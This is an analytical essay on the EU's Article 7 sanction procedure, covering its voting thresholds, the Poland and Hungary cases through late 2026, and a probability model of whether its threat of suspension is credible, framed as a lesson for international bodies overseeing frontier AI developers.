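# Unanimous Votes, Early Warnings and the Threat of Suspension: From EU Article 7 to International AI Bodies

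## How Article 7 works and what makes a threat of sanction credible

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the European Union (EU) suspend some of a member state's rights, including its vote, for serious and persistent breaches of the Union's founding values. The procedure has several stages, the hardest of which requires a unanimous vote of the other governments, and it has never led to a suspension. It is an open question whether the threat is credible, meaning that a government tempted to break the rules expects to be penalized. People designing international bodies with power over frontier AI developers (the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time) face the same question. They too must decide how many members have to agree before a developer loses permission to train or release a model, and how many warnings come first.

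The EU has 27 member states, and four of its institutions take part in the procedure. The European Commission is the executive. Voters elect the European Parliament directly. The Council consists of one minister from each government, and the European Council is a separate body made up of the presidents and prime ministers. Article 2 of the same treaty lists the values at stake: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including those of minorities.

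### From warning to suspension

Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* begins with a warning stage, in which the Council may determine that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the EU's values by a member state. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose this, and they must give reasons. The determination requires a majority of four fifths of the Council's members and the Parliament's consent. The Council must hear the accused government before it votes, and may also send it recommendations under the same voting rules. If the Council declares a clear risk, it must regularly check whether the grounds still hold. The accused state keeps all its membership rights at this stage.

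The heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, may determine by unanimous vote that a "serious and persistent breach" exists, after inviting the accused government to submit its observations. One third of the member states or the Commission can propose the finding. The Parliament cannot propose it, but must consent to it.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on Article 7* (2003) uses a hypothetical law to distinguish a clear risk of a serious breach from the breach itself. A law that lets a government abolish procedural guarantees in wartime is a clear risk, and using it, even in wartime, is a serious breach. A breach is persistent if it lasts. The Commission would accept as evidence, for instance, repeated judgments against the same state by the European Court of Human Rights, with no sign that its government meant to act on them. Individual injustices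 are not enough, however grave for the victim, because the problem must be systematic. The breach need not involve EU law, though. The Commission thought it paradoxical for the Union to ignore a serious breach merely because it happened in a field that states govern on their own.

Once the European Council has made the finding, the ministers in the Council may suspend "certain of the rights" that the state derives from the treaties. They decide by qualified majority and do not need the Parliament's consent. The treaty names only one of these rights, the state's vote in the Council. In *Busting the myths nuclear*, the EU law scholar Kochenov (2017) interprets "certain of the rights" to include economic rights as well, such as access to EU funds. The Council must consider how a suspension would affect people and companies. The accused state must still meet its own obligations, and the other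 states have no power to expel it. The Council may also decide not to act, because, as the European Commission pointed out, a finding permits penalties but does not require them.

The Council can later change or lift the suspension, again by qualified majority, if the situation in the country changes. Kochenov calls this very easy, and it is certainly easier than reaching a suspension. But the treaty sets no expiry date, so a large enough minority could keep a penalty in force after most governments had stopped supporting it.

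### Counting the votes

The vote counts follow from Article 354 of the EU's other main treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). The accused government has a hearing but no vote, and its state is not counted when the fractions are calculated. With 27 members, that leaves 26. Four fifths of 26 is 20.8, so a warning needs 21 votes. One third of 26 is 8.7, so nine states can start either procedure. For the suspension itself, Article 354 requires a qualified majority as defined in Article 238. In EUR-Lex's consolidated version (2016), this is 72 per cent of the participating states with 65 per cent of their population, so 19 of the 26 governments must agree.

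| Decision | Who may propose it | Votes needed among 26 states | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | 9 states, the Commission or the Parliament | 21 in the Council | Same as a vote against |
| Serious and persistent breach | 9 states or the Commission | No vote against in the European Council | None |
| Suspension of rights | No separate proposal required | 19 in the Council, with 65% of the population of the 26 | Same as a vote against |
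| Change or end of a suspension | No separate proposal required | 19 in the Council, with 65% of the population of the 26 | Same as a vote against |

Press figures differ slightly from these. European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) gives the warning vote as 21 out of 27. The 21 is correct, but only 26 members vote. Until the United Kingdom left in 2020, the EU had 28 members, and the same four-fifths threshold required 22 votes out of 27.

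When the European Parliament acts under Article 7, two thirds of the votes cast must be in favour, and those votes must also amount to a majority of all its members. In September 2018 it proposed a warning against Hungary by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary argued that abstentions should count as votes cast. The proposal had 69 per cent support if abstentions were excluded (448 of 645), but under 65 per cent, too little to pass, if they were included (448 of 693). In *Hungary v Parliament* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the Parliament, reasoning that someone who abstains has declined to take a position and so has not cast a vote. Abstentions still matter for the second requirement, because members who abstain or are absent count towards the total membership.

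A news report in LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) on the prospect that the Parliament would end the Hungarian case puts the necessary majority at 480 of 719 members, or two thirds of the whole house. Under Article 354, the Parliament would need that many votes only if every member voted for or against. Absences and abstentions lower the number required, though it cannot fall below 360.

A suspension would also change how the Council votes on ordinary laws. Most EU laws begin as a Commission proposal and need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. With one state suspended, both shares would be calculated without it, so 15 of the remaining 26 governments could pass a law if they represented 65 per cent of those 26 states' population.

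### Unanimity, consensus and qualified majority

A qualified majority is any threshold above one half, and the EU's version counts population as well as states. Eight of the 26 governments can block a suspension by withholding their support, and so can a smaller group whose countries hold more than 35 per cent of the population. Under unanimity, one vote against is enough to block a decision, but the government that casts it has to do so openly. A government that merely has doubts can abstain and let the decision through. The Court read the treaty this way, concluding that its drafters wanted to make sure an abstention could not prevent a finding of breach.

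Consensus is less formal than a unanimous vote but can be harder to reach. Instead of holding a vote, the chair establishes that no member objects, and the decision is adopted. A single objection blocks it, and the prospect of one often keeps the item off the agenda, so that no member has to go on record. Unless the rules exclude the accused member, it can also block its own punishment. The European Council takes most of its decisions by consensus, but for Article 7 the treaty requires a vote, excludes the accused state and prevents abstentions from blocking a decision. This makes Article 7 one of the milder forms of unanimity.

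The governments cannot easily soften the unanimity requirement further. The EU treaties contain a simplified procedure for moving certain decisions from unanimity to qualified majority, but Article 353, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes the voting rules in Article 354 from it. Governments would have to use the ordinary treaty amendment procedure, which requires ratification by every member state, including any that expects to be accused.

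### Two common errors

Under Article 7, all member states except the accused must agree that a breach exists, after which 19 governments can suspend the country's voting rights. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Article 7(2) and (3) TEU mechanism (sanctions arm)* (2020) treats these as distinct phases, but accounts of Article 7 often attach the unanimity requirement to the suspension. LB.ua, relaying the broadcaster Euronews, reported that suspending a country's voting rights takes the unanimous support of all member states. The confusion is understandable because official summaries run the two phases together. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* covers both under the heading "Sanctions (article 7(2))", although the power to suspend comes from Article 7(3).

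A single government can block the process only at the finding. If it does not vote against the finding, the Council can then impose, tighten or ease a penalty without another unanimous vote. Blocking those decisions takes eight governments, or governments representing a sizeable share of the population.

The European Council can legally find a breach without a prior warning, so it is also an error to treat the warning as a required first step. The European Commission wrote in 2003 that the breach mechanism can be used without first activating the warning mechanism, and Kochenov complains that politicians constantly forget this. Verfassungsblog's *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* defends the same reading and adds that if the heads of government can agree unanimously that a breach exists, their ministers could presumably have reached the four-fifths majority needed to find a mere risk of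 one.

That presumption is reasonable, with one odd exception. Suppose that 20 governments favour action and six abstain. A warning would fail, one vote short of the 21 it needs, but a finding of breach would pass because nobody voted against it. Governments that are reluctant to act but unwilling to defend the accused openly can therefore block a warning by abstaining, while they would have to vote against the graver finding to stop it. The rules allow this outcome, though heads of government seem unlikely to condemn a fellow member when six of them abstain.

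### Where the stages came from

Kochenov traces the idea of a sanction back to 1978, when the Commission considered one as Greece, which had recently emerged from military rule, prepared to join. In 1984 the Parliament put a sanctions clause into a draft treaty that never entered into force. The clause gave the Court of Justice the key role in establishing a breach.

The governments created Article 7 in the Treaty of Amsterdam, which they signed in 1997 as they prepared to admit formerly communist states. They kept for themselves the power to decide whether a member state was in breach. The European Commission suggested repeatedly, before Amsterdam and again before the next treaty, that the Court should be able to review whether a breach had occurred, but without success. The Court can still examine a finding of risk or breach only for procedural faults, and only if the accused state asks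 it to within a month.

The Amsterdam clause provided for a penalty but no warning. This gap became clear within a year of the clause's entry into force, when the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government in early 2000. The other fourteen member states wanted to react at once, but Article 7 applied only to a serious and persistent breach, which a cabinet that had just taken office could hardly have committed. They turned to measures outside the treaties, chiefly a freeze on political contacts with Vienna. Kochenov regards these measures as illegal and notes that no EU institution ever accused Austria of violating the Union's values.

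Three "wise men", Martti Ahtisaari, Jochen Frowein and Marcelino Oreja, then examined the Austrian government's record, and after their report the fourteen lifted the measures. Kochenov takes the report to mean that there had been no good reason for the measures, but he writes as an advocate and that wording is his own. More usefully, he observes that EU officials went on citing Austria as a lesson in the dangers of Article 7, although nobody had used it against Austria.

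Governments responded with the Treaty of Nice, in force from February 2003, which added the warning stage. The European Commission welcomed it as a way to act before the damage was done. The Nice text also allowed the Council to ask "independent persons" for a report on the country in question, much like the earlier wise men, but this provision has since been removed from the article. Verfassungsblog explains the change by saying that the original clause had gone unused and the governments thought something was better than nothing. The warning stage added an easier step before the unanimous vote, which remained unchanged.

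### A condition for credibility

A threat is credible when its target expects the other side to carry it out often enough, and at high enough cost, to make the breach not worth it. In symbols:

p × C > G

Here p is the target's estimate of the probability of the sanction, C is the harm the sanction would do to the target, and G is what the target gains from the breach. If a government thinks the chance of suspension is one in ten, the harm from suspension must be more than ten times the gain from the breach to deter it. The breaches that Article 7 covers are particularly hard to deter because G can be large. A government that takes control of courts and broadcasters may win extra years in office, and few penalties an international body can impose matter as much to a politician.

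The probability p is itself the product of the probabilities of four steps. Someone has to open the procedure, the Parliament has to consent, the European Council has to make the finding, and the Council then has to suspend. This makes p no higher than the probability of the least likely step. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the one before had succeeded, p would be about 41 per cent.

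A stylised calculation shows that small doubts among governments can block a punishment under a unanimity rule far more easily than under a four-fifths rule. If each of the 26 other governments has a one-in-ten chance of voting against punishing the accused, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the power of 26, or 6.5 per cent. Under a four-fifths rule, with the same doubts, the chance of success is about 96 per cent. If the chance of a "no" falls to one in fifty, unanimity succeeds 59 per cent of the time. These percentages do not forecast any actual vote, because real governments do not decide independently. They have allies, party ties and favours to repay, and the accused usually knows which of them it can count on.

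The cost C includes the legal side effects of the earlier steps as well as the suspension itself. EU states normally do not consider asylum claims from one another's citizens, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Parliament's 2018 proposal was enough to lift that bar for Hungarians, before any vote in the Council. A finding of breach can also open the way to suspending, for the state concerned, the European arrest warrant, the system under which member states surrender suspects to one another. These effects are modest compared with losing a vote. A public rebuke is also embarrassing, but Kochenov doubts that shame does much to a government that has chosen its course deliberately, unless sanctions could follow. He argues that a low p at the end of the procedure therefore weakens the warning at the beginning as well, but he has not tested this.

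Timing also matters, because a penalty that may come in eight years deters politicians less than the same penalty next spring, especially if they face an election in between. Article 7 sets no timetable for the warning stage. European Movement Ireland (2025) notes that the Council may hold as many hearings as it likes, over any length of time, without ever having to vote.

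## What happened when Article 7 was opened against Poland and Hungary

The EU has opened Article 7 twice, both times at the warning stage. The Commission proposed a warning against Poland in December 2017 and withdrew the proposal in May 2024. The Parliament proposed one against Hungary in September 2018, and it was still pending in early December 2026. Ministers questioned both governments at hearings over several years but never voted on either proposal.

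### The 2014 framework

The Polish case began under a procedure that is not in the treaties. In March 2014 the Commission adopted a rule-of-law framework, a set of steps to take before resorting to Article 7. José Manuel Barroso, then the Commission's president, had complained in 2012 that the EU had nothing between political persuasion and the "nuclear option" of Article 7. By then the Commission had clashed with France over the expulsion of Roma, with Hungary over the forced early retirement of judges, and with Romania over its government's attacks on the constitutional court. It had not been willing to start Article 7 in any of these disputes.

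The framework has three steps. The Commission first assesses whether a country faces a systemic threat to the rule of law and, if it thinks so, sends the government a confidential opinion. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it publishes a recommendation with a deadline. It then checks what the government has done and, if that is too little, may propose a warning under Article 7. The Commission takes these steps alone, without a vote by the other governments, and cannot impose a penalty during this process.

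The Council's lawyers concluded in May 2014 that the treaties gave the Commission no power to create such a procedure. That December the governments set up their own annual discussion of the rule of law, which named no country. The Commission kept its framework but has used it only once, against Poland. The Parliament asked it in 2015 to use the framework against Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government had rewritten the constitution and much of the law on courts and media since 2010. The Commission had designed the framework partly with Hungary in mind, but it declined, saying that it saw no systemic threat there.

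### Poland: from the first opinion to the proposal

The nationalist party Law and Justice won Poland's parliamentary election in October 2015 and immediately began a fight over the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. The outgoing parliament had elected five judges to the Tribunal. The president, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear them in, and the new majority elected five others. The Tribunal held that the outgoing parliament had validly elected three of the original five, but those three never took their seats. The government also refused to publish some of the Tribunal's judgments, which under Polish law kept them from taking effect.

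The Commission opened the framework in January 2016 and sent its opinion in June. It then issued recommendations in July 2016, December 2016 and July 2017, giving the Polish government three months to comply, then two months, then one. The government rejected each of them. Meanwhile, it extended its changes from the Tribunal to the rest of the court system, so each recommendation covered more than the one before.

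On 20 December 2017 the Commission issued both a fourth recommendation and its reasoned proposal for a warning under Article 7. The Commission counted more than 13 laws in two years that affected the structure of the Polish justice system. Its two main grounds were that Poland no longer had a constitutional court that could independently review legislation, and that the new laws put the other courts under political control. One law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would remove 27 of the 72 judges unless the president chose to keep them. Another let the lower house of parliament pick the 15 judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates new judges. Previously, judges had chosen these members. A new procedure, the extraordinary appeal, allowed the Supreme Court to reopen final judgments that were many years old.

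The Commission offered to reconsider if the government complied within three months. The Parliament endorsed the proposal on 1 March 2018 by 422 votes to 147, with 48 abstentions. The vote was a political statement of support, because Article 7 requires the Parliament's consent only when the Council is ready to declare a risk.

### What the Polish government changed

In March 2018 the Polish government answered with a white paper that defended its reforms and compared them with the rules in other EU countries. In the following weeks its parliamentary majority passed amendments that set equal retirement ages for male and female judges in the ordinary courts and made it somewhat harder for the justice minister to dismiss court presidents. The government also published the Tribunal judgments it had withheld, but labelled them unlawful. The Commission thought these changes did not address the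 main problems. Ministers from the other states questioned the Polish representative at Council hearings in June, September and December 2018.

The largest reversal came during this period, in November 2018, when the Polish parliament let the retired Supreme Court judges return to work. The Court of Justice had ordered this a month earlier, in a separate lawsuit that the Commission had brought under the EU's ordinary procedure for breaches of EU law, so it is hard to credit the hearings with the reversal.

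After the December 2018 hearing, the Council did not hold another on Poland for two and a half years. In December 2019, the governing majority passed a law that allowed judges to be disciplined for questioning whether other judges had been properly appointed. In September 2020, the Parliament voted by 513 to 148, with 33 abstentions, to ask the Council to widen the case beyond the courts to elections and fundamental rights. The Council did not act on this request, though it held further hearings in June 2021 and February 2022. Between those two hearings, the Constitutional Tribunal, by then filled with the governing party's appointees, ruled that parts of the EU treaty were incompatible with the Polish constitution.

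In 2022 the Polish government abolished the Supreme Court chamber that disciplined judges, again after an order from the Court of Justice, while court fines were accumulating and the EU was withholding money. It never gave up parliament's power to choose the judges on the National Council or seated the three judges it had kept off the Tribunal, though both issues had been central complaints in the Commission's proposal.

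### How the Polish case closed

Law and Justice lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk, a former president of the European Council, formed a government in December. In February 2024 his justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented the other EU governments with a plan to restore the independence of the courts. The Commission announced on 6 May that it no longer saw a clear risk of a serious breach, and withdrew its proposal on 29 May, almost six and a half years after making it.

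The Commission closed the case against Poland because it trusted the new government's intentions, long before that government had repaired the damage. It cited the government's legislative plan, its acceptance that EU law takes precedence over national law, its commitment to carry out the European courts' judgments, and its decision to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Few of the planned laws had been passed, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto them. Judges nominated by the disputed National Council of the Judiciary were still on the bench.

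Because the Commission had made the proposal, it could withdraw it without a vote by the governments or the Parliament. The other EU governments never had to say whether they agreed with the Commission.

### Hungary: the vote of September 2018

The Hungarian case began in the Parliament because the Commission did not want to start it. In May 2017 the Parliament instructed its Committee on Civil Liberties to prepare a proposal. Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), led the work. Her report listed twelve areas of concern, including the constitutional and electoral system, the courts, corruption, the media, universities, churches, civil society groups, the Roma and Jewish minorities, and the treatment of asylum seekers. The Hungarian case was therefore much broader than the Polish one, which was almost entirely about the justice system.

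The full Parliament adopted the proposal on 12 September 2018 by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary later challenged this vote in court. The proposal cleared the two-thirds threshold by 18 votes, but would have fallen 14 short if abstentions had counted as votes cast.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, then belonged to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament. Sargentini's proposal could not have reached a two-thirds majority without the EPP's votes, and most of the group's members voted for it. The EPP still kept Fidesz as a member. According to the Croatian news site tportal, Fidesz left in 2021, when it seemed likely that the EPP would otherwise expel it.

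### The court challenge

In October 2018, Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the vote (Case C-650/18). It argued that leaving out the abstentions was undemocratic and contrary to the treaty, and that it treated members unequally because those who abstained had no influence on the outcome.

The Parliament replied that the Court could not hear the case, because the proposal was a preparatory step without legal force and the treaty allows review only of what the Council and the European Council decide later. The Court ruled that a government could challenge the proposal because it already had legal effects, having changed the rules for Hungarians seeking asylum in other EU states. But the judges considered only procedural faults, as they would in reviewing a finding by the governments, and did not examine whether Hungary was endangering the EU's values.

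On 3 June 2021 the Court rejected Hungary's challenge. Besides interpreting the words "votes cast", it pointed out that the Parliament had told its members before the vote how it would treat abstentions, so anyone who abstained knew the effect. The lawsuit lasted more than two and a half years but did not formally suspend the Article 7 procedure, and the Council held two hearings while it was pending.

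### Eight years of hearings

The first hearing on Hungary took place on 16 September 2019, a year after the Parliament's vote. Others followed in December 2019, June 2021, May 2022, November 2022, May 2023 and June 2024, and the eighth was on 27 May 2025. Ministers held more hearings in October 2025 and, after Hungary changed its government, in June and October 2026.

The pace depended largely on the Council's presidency, which rotates among governments every six months and controls the agenda. Some presidencies scheduled no hearing. Hungary held the presidency itself in the second half of 2024, and the Council held no hearing on it between June 2024 and May 2025. The governments also excluded the Parliament from the hearings. The Commission set out the concerns about Hungary, although the Parliament had made the proposal.

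The Council never followed its hearings on Hungary or Poland with recommendations. Neither government therefore received a list of demands with a deadline from the Council, though the Commission had given Poland four such lists. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026) attributes the lack of decisive steps to insufficient support among the member states. Presidencies probably did expect too little support, but nobody called a vote, so the actual level was never established.

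Hungary passed a law in March 2025 that banned LGBT events, and that spring 20 member states signed a joint declaration rejecting it. Human Rights Watch (2025) called this majority unprecedented when it urged ministers to go further at the October hearing and to examine Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court under Article 7. A warning needs a four-fifths majority, or 21 votes, so the signatories were one short. Some of the 20 might also have refused to support a warning, because signing a statement against one law is easier than voting that a fellow member may be about to breach the EU's values. But the count still suggests that the majority was within reach in 2025, if a presidency had been willing to look for the last vote.

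### The Parliament repeats itself

While the Council held hearings, the Parliament kept passing resolutions. Some asked ministers to hurry, and later ones asked for sanctions. The table gives the votes on five of the resolutions on Hungary. The last column leaves out abstentions, a method the Court approved.

| Date | What the Parliament voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
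| May 2017 | Order to prepare a proposal under Article 7 | 393 | 221 | 64 | 64% |
| September 2018 | Proposal for a warning | 448 | 197 | 48 | 69% |
| September 2022 | First interim report | 433 | 123 | 28 | 78% |
| April 2024 | Resolution on the hearings | 399 | 117 | 28 | 77% |
| November 2025 | Second interim report | 415 | 193 | 28 | 68% |

Only the September 2018 vote required a two-thirds majority. The Parliament can adopt an interim report by an ordinary majority. Such a report lets it comment on a proposal still before the Council, but does not restart the procedure or oblige the Council to respond.

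The 2022 report said that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. An AFP story in Oman Observer quoted Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, telling MEPs that the Commission shared "a large number of concerns" about the country. The Commission or a group of nine states could have proposed a finding of breach to the heads of government at any point, but none ever did. The Parliament, which cannot make such a proposal, called on the European Council in January 2024 to examine whether Hungary was in serious and persistent breach. That April it voted on the ongoing hearings again. HowTheyVote.eu's *Ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Hungary* (2024) records that 161 members did not take part, and that the text raised doubts about Hungary's ability to chair the Council credibly later that year.

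The second interim report followed a fact-finding visit to Hungary from 14 to 16 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2025). The Committee on Civil Liberties adopted the draft by 51 votes to 21, with two abstentions. The committee revisited the twelve original concerns and wanted the Council to move from prevention to sanctions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Hungary’s rule of law crisis is deepening, Civil Liberties Committee MEPs warn*. Telex's *EP condemns Hungarian government's "deliberate and systematic efforts"* (2025) reports that only one amendment passed in the plenary on 25 November. It expressed concern about unlabelled AI-generated political content, including deepfake videos on channels close to Orbán's party, ahead of the 2026 election.

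The European Parliament's official summary, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, says conditions had worsened considerably since 2018 and deplores the lack of decisive action by the Commission and the Council. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian liberal MEP and former prime minister, said in the same month that she and her colleagues had lost count of the hearings. She wanted the governments to find that Hungary was in breach and begin sanctions, up to suspending its vote.

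The share in favour had nevertheless fallen by nine points since April 2024. Voters had elected a new Parliament in between, with more members from parties to the right of the EPP. With 68 per cent in favour, the 2025 resolution would only just have met the two-thirds threshold required for the original proposal.

### Orbán's defeat and the dispute over closure

Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026, after he had been in office for 16 years. His successor, Péter Magyar, leads the Tisza party, which sits with the EPP in the European Parliament. tportal reports that by November his government had changed more than a hundred laws, mainly to restore the independence of the courts and fight corruption. The new government ended the state of emergency under which Orbán's government had ruled by decree, and opened the country to the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

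Magyar wanted a quick end to the Article 7 procedure. After meeting the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, in June, he said they had agreed to conclude it by autumn, possibly in October. Metsola was more careful. According to bne IntelliNews, she said the Parliament was still assessing whether it had grounds to close the file and would have to go through the necessary steps. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that MEPs planned a mission to Hungary in October to judge the new government's progress, and that a final decision was expected early in 2027. By late November, the expected date had been brought forward to December.

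The Commission could not close Hungary's case as it had closed Poland's. Before the Council's meeting of 13 October 2026, justice commissioner Michael McGrath told reporters that his role was to assess the situation in Hungary. According to European Pravda, he praised "very good progress" but said that the decision to close the case belonged to the Parliament, which had started the procedure, or to the Council, which could end its own discussions. The Council did not end them that day.

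On 24 November the Parliament debated the matter in Strasbourg. The EPP Group claimed in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, published the same day, that Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's core values and that the case concerned past violations. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish member of the group, conceded that six months could not undo years of damage but wanted the Parliament to recognise the effort. Social Democrats, Greens and the Left thought it was too soon to end the proceedings because much remained to be done on the courts, corruption and human rights. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Social Democrat, said in the debate that trust was good but proof and control were better, and that what had happened in her country could happen again anywhere in Europe.

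Parties further right also wanted the case closed, but because they had always rejected it. Kinga Gál of Fidesz, first vice-president of the Patriots for Europe group, described it as blackmail of the previous Hungarian government, according to ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026). Her allies accused the EU of a double standard and claimed that Magyar's government was holding political prisoners. By supporting closure, the Patriots would help Magyar, whom they oppose, end a procedure they consider unjust to Orbán.

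Reports differ on the liberals' position. tportal concluded from the debate that they would not join the EPP in voting for closure. ABC Color quotes Wilmès, who had called for sanctions a year earlier, as suggesting that the Parliament reconsider the case and send a message of encouragement, though not a "blank cheque". Both accounts could be true if the group was divided.

### Which majority applies in December

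As of 4 December 2026, the Parliament had not voted. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists Hungary among the November session's debates. Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the vote was due at the December session and that the Patriots would table their own text demanding immediate and unconditional closure of the procedure.

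According to tportal, closing the procedure takes a two-thirds majority, but the article does not specify two thirds of what. The treaty has no separate rule for withdrawing a proposal. Article 354 covers the Parliament's votes "for the purposes of Article 7", and the natural reading is that withdrawing a proposal takes the same majority as making one, which is two thirds of the votes cast, with at least 360 of the 719 members in favour. An ordinary resolution urging the EU institutions to end the case would need only a simple majority. The Fidesz statement reproduced by Gondola describes the December text as a political resolution of this kind. If that is correct, the Parliament could adopt it without formally withdrawing its proposal, and the Council would have to decide how to respond.

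The difference could decide the outcome. Based on group sizes in 2025, the EPP and the three groups to its right have about 380 members, enough for a simple majority. Adding all of the roughly 75 liberals would give them about 455. They would need 480 if every member voted for or against, but around 40 abstentions or absences among the remaining members would lower the threshold enough for 455 votes to meet it. Hungary's new government may therefore need the rule that abstentions do not count, which Hungary unsuccessfully challenged in court, to end the case.

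A little over a third of the votes cast could also keep the proposal in place against a government that did not commit the acts described in it. McGrath told MEPs that the Council would take account of the Parliament's decision, so a failed vote might leave the case open for some time. Ministers could still end their own discussions earlier.

### How far the procedure went

The Council never held the four-fifths vote on a warning. The European Council never held the unanimous vote on a breach, because neither the Commission nor any group of states asked it to. Governments avoided both votes, though they could have forced the first. Under the Council's rules of procedure, the presidency must open a vote if a member or the Commission asks for it and a majority of members agrees. Fourteen governments could have done this at any time after a hearing and learned whether 21 were willing to act.

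Both cases therefore stopped before the unanimity rule could apply directly. Ministers may have held back because they didn't expect to reach the four-fifths majority needed for a warning. They may also have seen little point in a warning when a single ally could block the finding of breach, as the Polish and Hungarian governments had promised to do for each other. The dates and votes fit either explanation.

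| Stage | What it allows | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 framework | The Commission sends an opinion and recommendations | One opinion, four recommendations | Never opened |
| Reasoned proposal | The Council can begin to consider a warning | Commission, December 2017 | Parliament, September 2018 |
| Hearings | Ministers question the accused government | At least five, 2018 to 2022 | Eight by May 2025, three more by October 2026 |
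| Council recommendations | The Council tells the government what to change | None | None |
| Clear risk of a serious breach | A formal warning, with no loss of rights | No vote held | No vote held |
| Serious and persistent breach | The Council may then suspend rights | Never proposed | Never proposed |
| Suspension | The state loses its Council vote or other rights | Never reached | Never reached |
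| Closure | The procedure ends | Commission withdrew its proposal, May 2024 | Pending on 4 December 2026 |

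## The view that unanimity makes the threat empty

Many EU lawyers, political scientists and members of the European Parliament blame the unanimity rule for Article 7's record. They argue that an accused government needs only one ally among the other 26, because a single vote against the finding of breach blocks any sanctions. With that ally, the government knows it will keep its vote in the Council, so it has little reason to obey a warning that rests on the threat of losing it. The argument is older than the EU. In 1946, American negotiators demanded in the Baruch Plan for atomic energy that no state should be able to veto punishment.

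Two years before Article 7 was first used, Fekete and Czina (2015) called it no more than "theoretically attractive" in *Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union*. They thought it could not properly defend the EU's values, though other governments might still invoke it as a last resort in political arguments with an unwilling member. After the Commission opened the case against Poland, King's College London's *Article 7 TEU and the Polish case* predicted that the Commission's proposal would probably have no lasting impact because of the political climate and the onerous procedure.

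Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton University, wrote *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (Verfassungsblog, 2016) a few days before a Commission deadline for Poland to publish its Constitutional Tribunal's judgments and obey them. The Polish government seemed ready to let the deadline pass, and she thought this was because it could "see ahead to the endgame". If nobody could impose a sanction at the last step, the government lost nothing by defying the Commission earlier. Game theorists call this backward induction, where a player predicts the final move and chooses the earlier moves accordingly.

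### What the voting rule does to the odds

If each of the 26 other governments independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a finding of breach, the finding passes about 6.5 per cent of the time if all 26 must agree and about 96 per cent of the time if 21 votes are enough.

Rearranging the credibility condition, p × C > G, gives the smallest cost that would deter:

C > G ÷ p

To deter the government, the loss from suspension must be about 15 times the gain from the breach if p is 6.5 per cent, but only about 4 per cent larger than the gain if p is 96 per cent. Both figures understate the loss needed because they assume that every other step in the procedure succeeds.

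A larger EU would widen the gap. With ten more members, 36 governments would vote on a finding. The chance of unanimity would fall to 2.3 per cent, so the loss from suspension would have to be about 44 times the gain to deter a breach. The chance of reaching a four-fifths majority, or 29 votes, would be nearly 98 per cent.

The results change a good deal with the assumptions about how governments behave:

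| How the 26 governments behave | Chance under unanimity | Cost needed to deter | Chance if 21 votes are enough | Cost needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supports with 90% probability, independently | 6.5% | 15 times the gain | 96% | 1.04 times the gain |
| Each has an 80% chance of voting for, 10% of abstaining, 10% of voting against | 6.5% | 15 times the gain | 58% | 1.7 times the gain |
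| All move together, with a 90% chance of support | 90% | 1.1 times the gain | 90% | 1.1 times the gain |
| One always votes against, the other 25 support with 90% probability | 0 | No cost is enough | 90% | 1.1 times the gain |

Abstentions narrow the difference between the two rules, because they count against a finding only under the four-fifths rule. If a tenth of governments would rather abstain than vote for or against, the four-fifths rule produces a finding only slightly more than half the time, though still about nine times as often as unanimity does.

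The model's weakest assumption is that governments vote independently. They watch one another, belong to the same party families and dislike being alone. If they all voted together, the voting rule would make no difference, so 6.5 per cent is too low for governments that mostly follow a common lead. But if the accused has one committed ally, the probability is zero, even if the other 25 governments are certain to vote in favour. Under a 21-vote rule, the same ally would lower the chance of success only from 96 to 90 per cent, and it would take six such allies to make the sanction impossible.

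An ally that has promised a veto might still abstain. But if the target thinks its ally is 95 per cent likely to keep its word, it will put the chance of suspension, p, at no more than 5 per cent. The harm from suspension would then have to be more than 20 times the gain from the breach to deter it.

### The promises to veto

On 8 January 2016 Viktor Orbán announced that Hungary would block any Article 7 sanctions against Poland. Law and Justice had won its election less than three months earlier, and the Commission had not yet held its planned meeting on the Polish courts. The Polish government later gave Hungary the same assurance. In March 2018, Scheppele and her fellow EU lawyer Laurent Pech described these mutual promises to vote against sanctions in *Is Article 7 Really the EU's "Nuclear Option"?*, published on Verfassungsblog.

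Polish leaders behaved as if they believed in this protection. In December 2017, within hours of the launch of Article 7, President Andrzej Duda signed two of the laws the Commission objected to. Majalla's *Europe's Authoritarian Equilibrium* attributes this to his confidence that his friends in Budapest would veto any sanctions. A year later, a Polish minister declared Article 7 dead and the Commission beaten, a claim that opens Kochenov's (2019) essay on the state of the rule of law in the EU.

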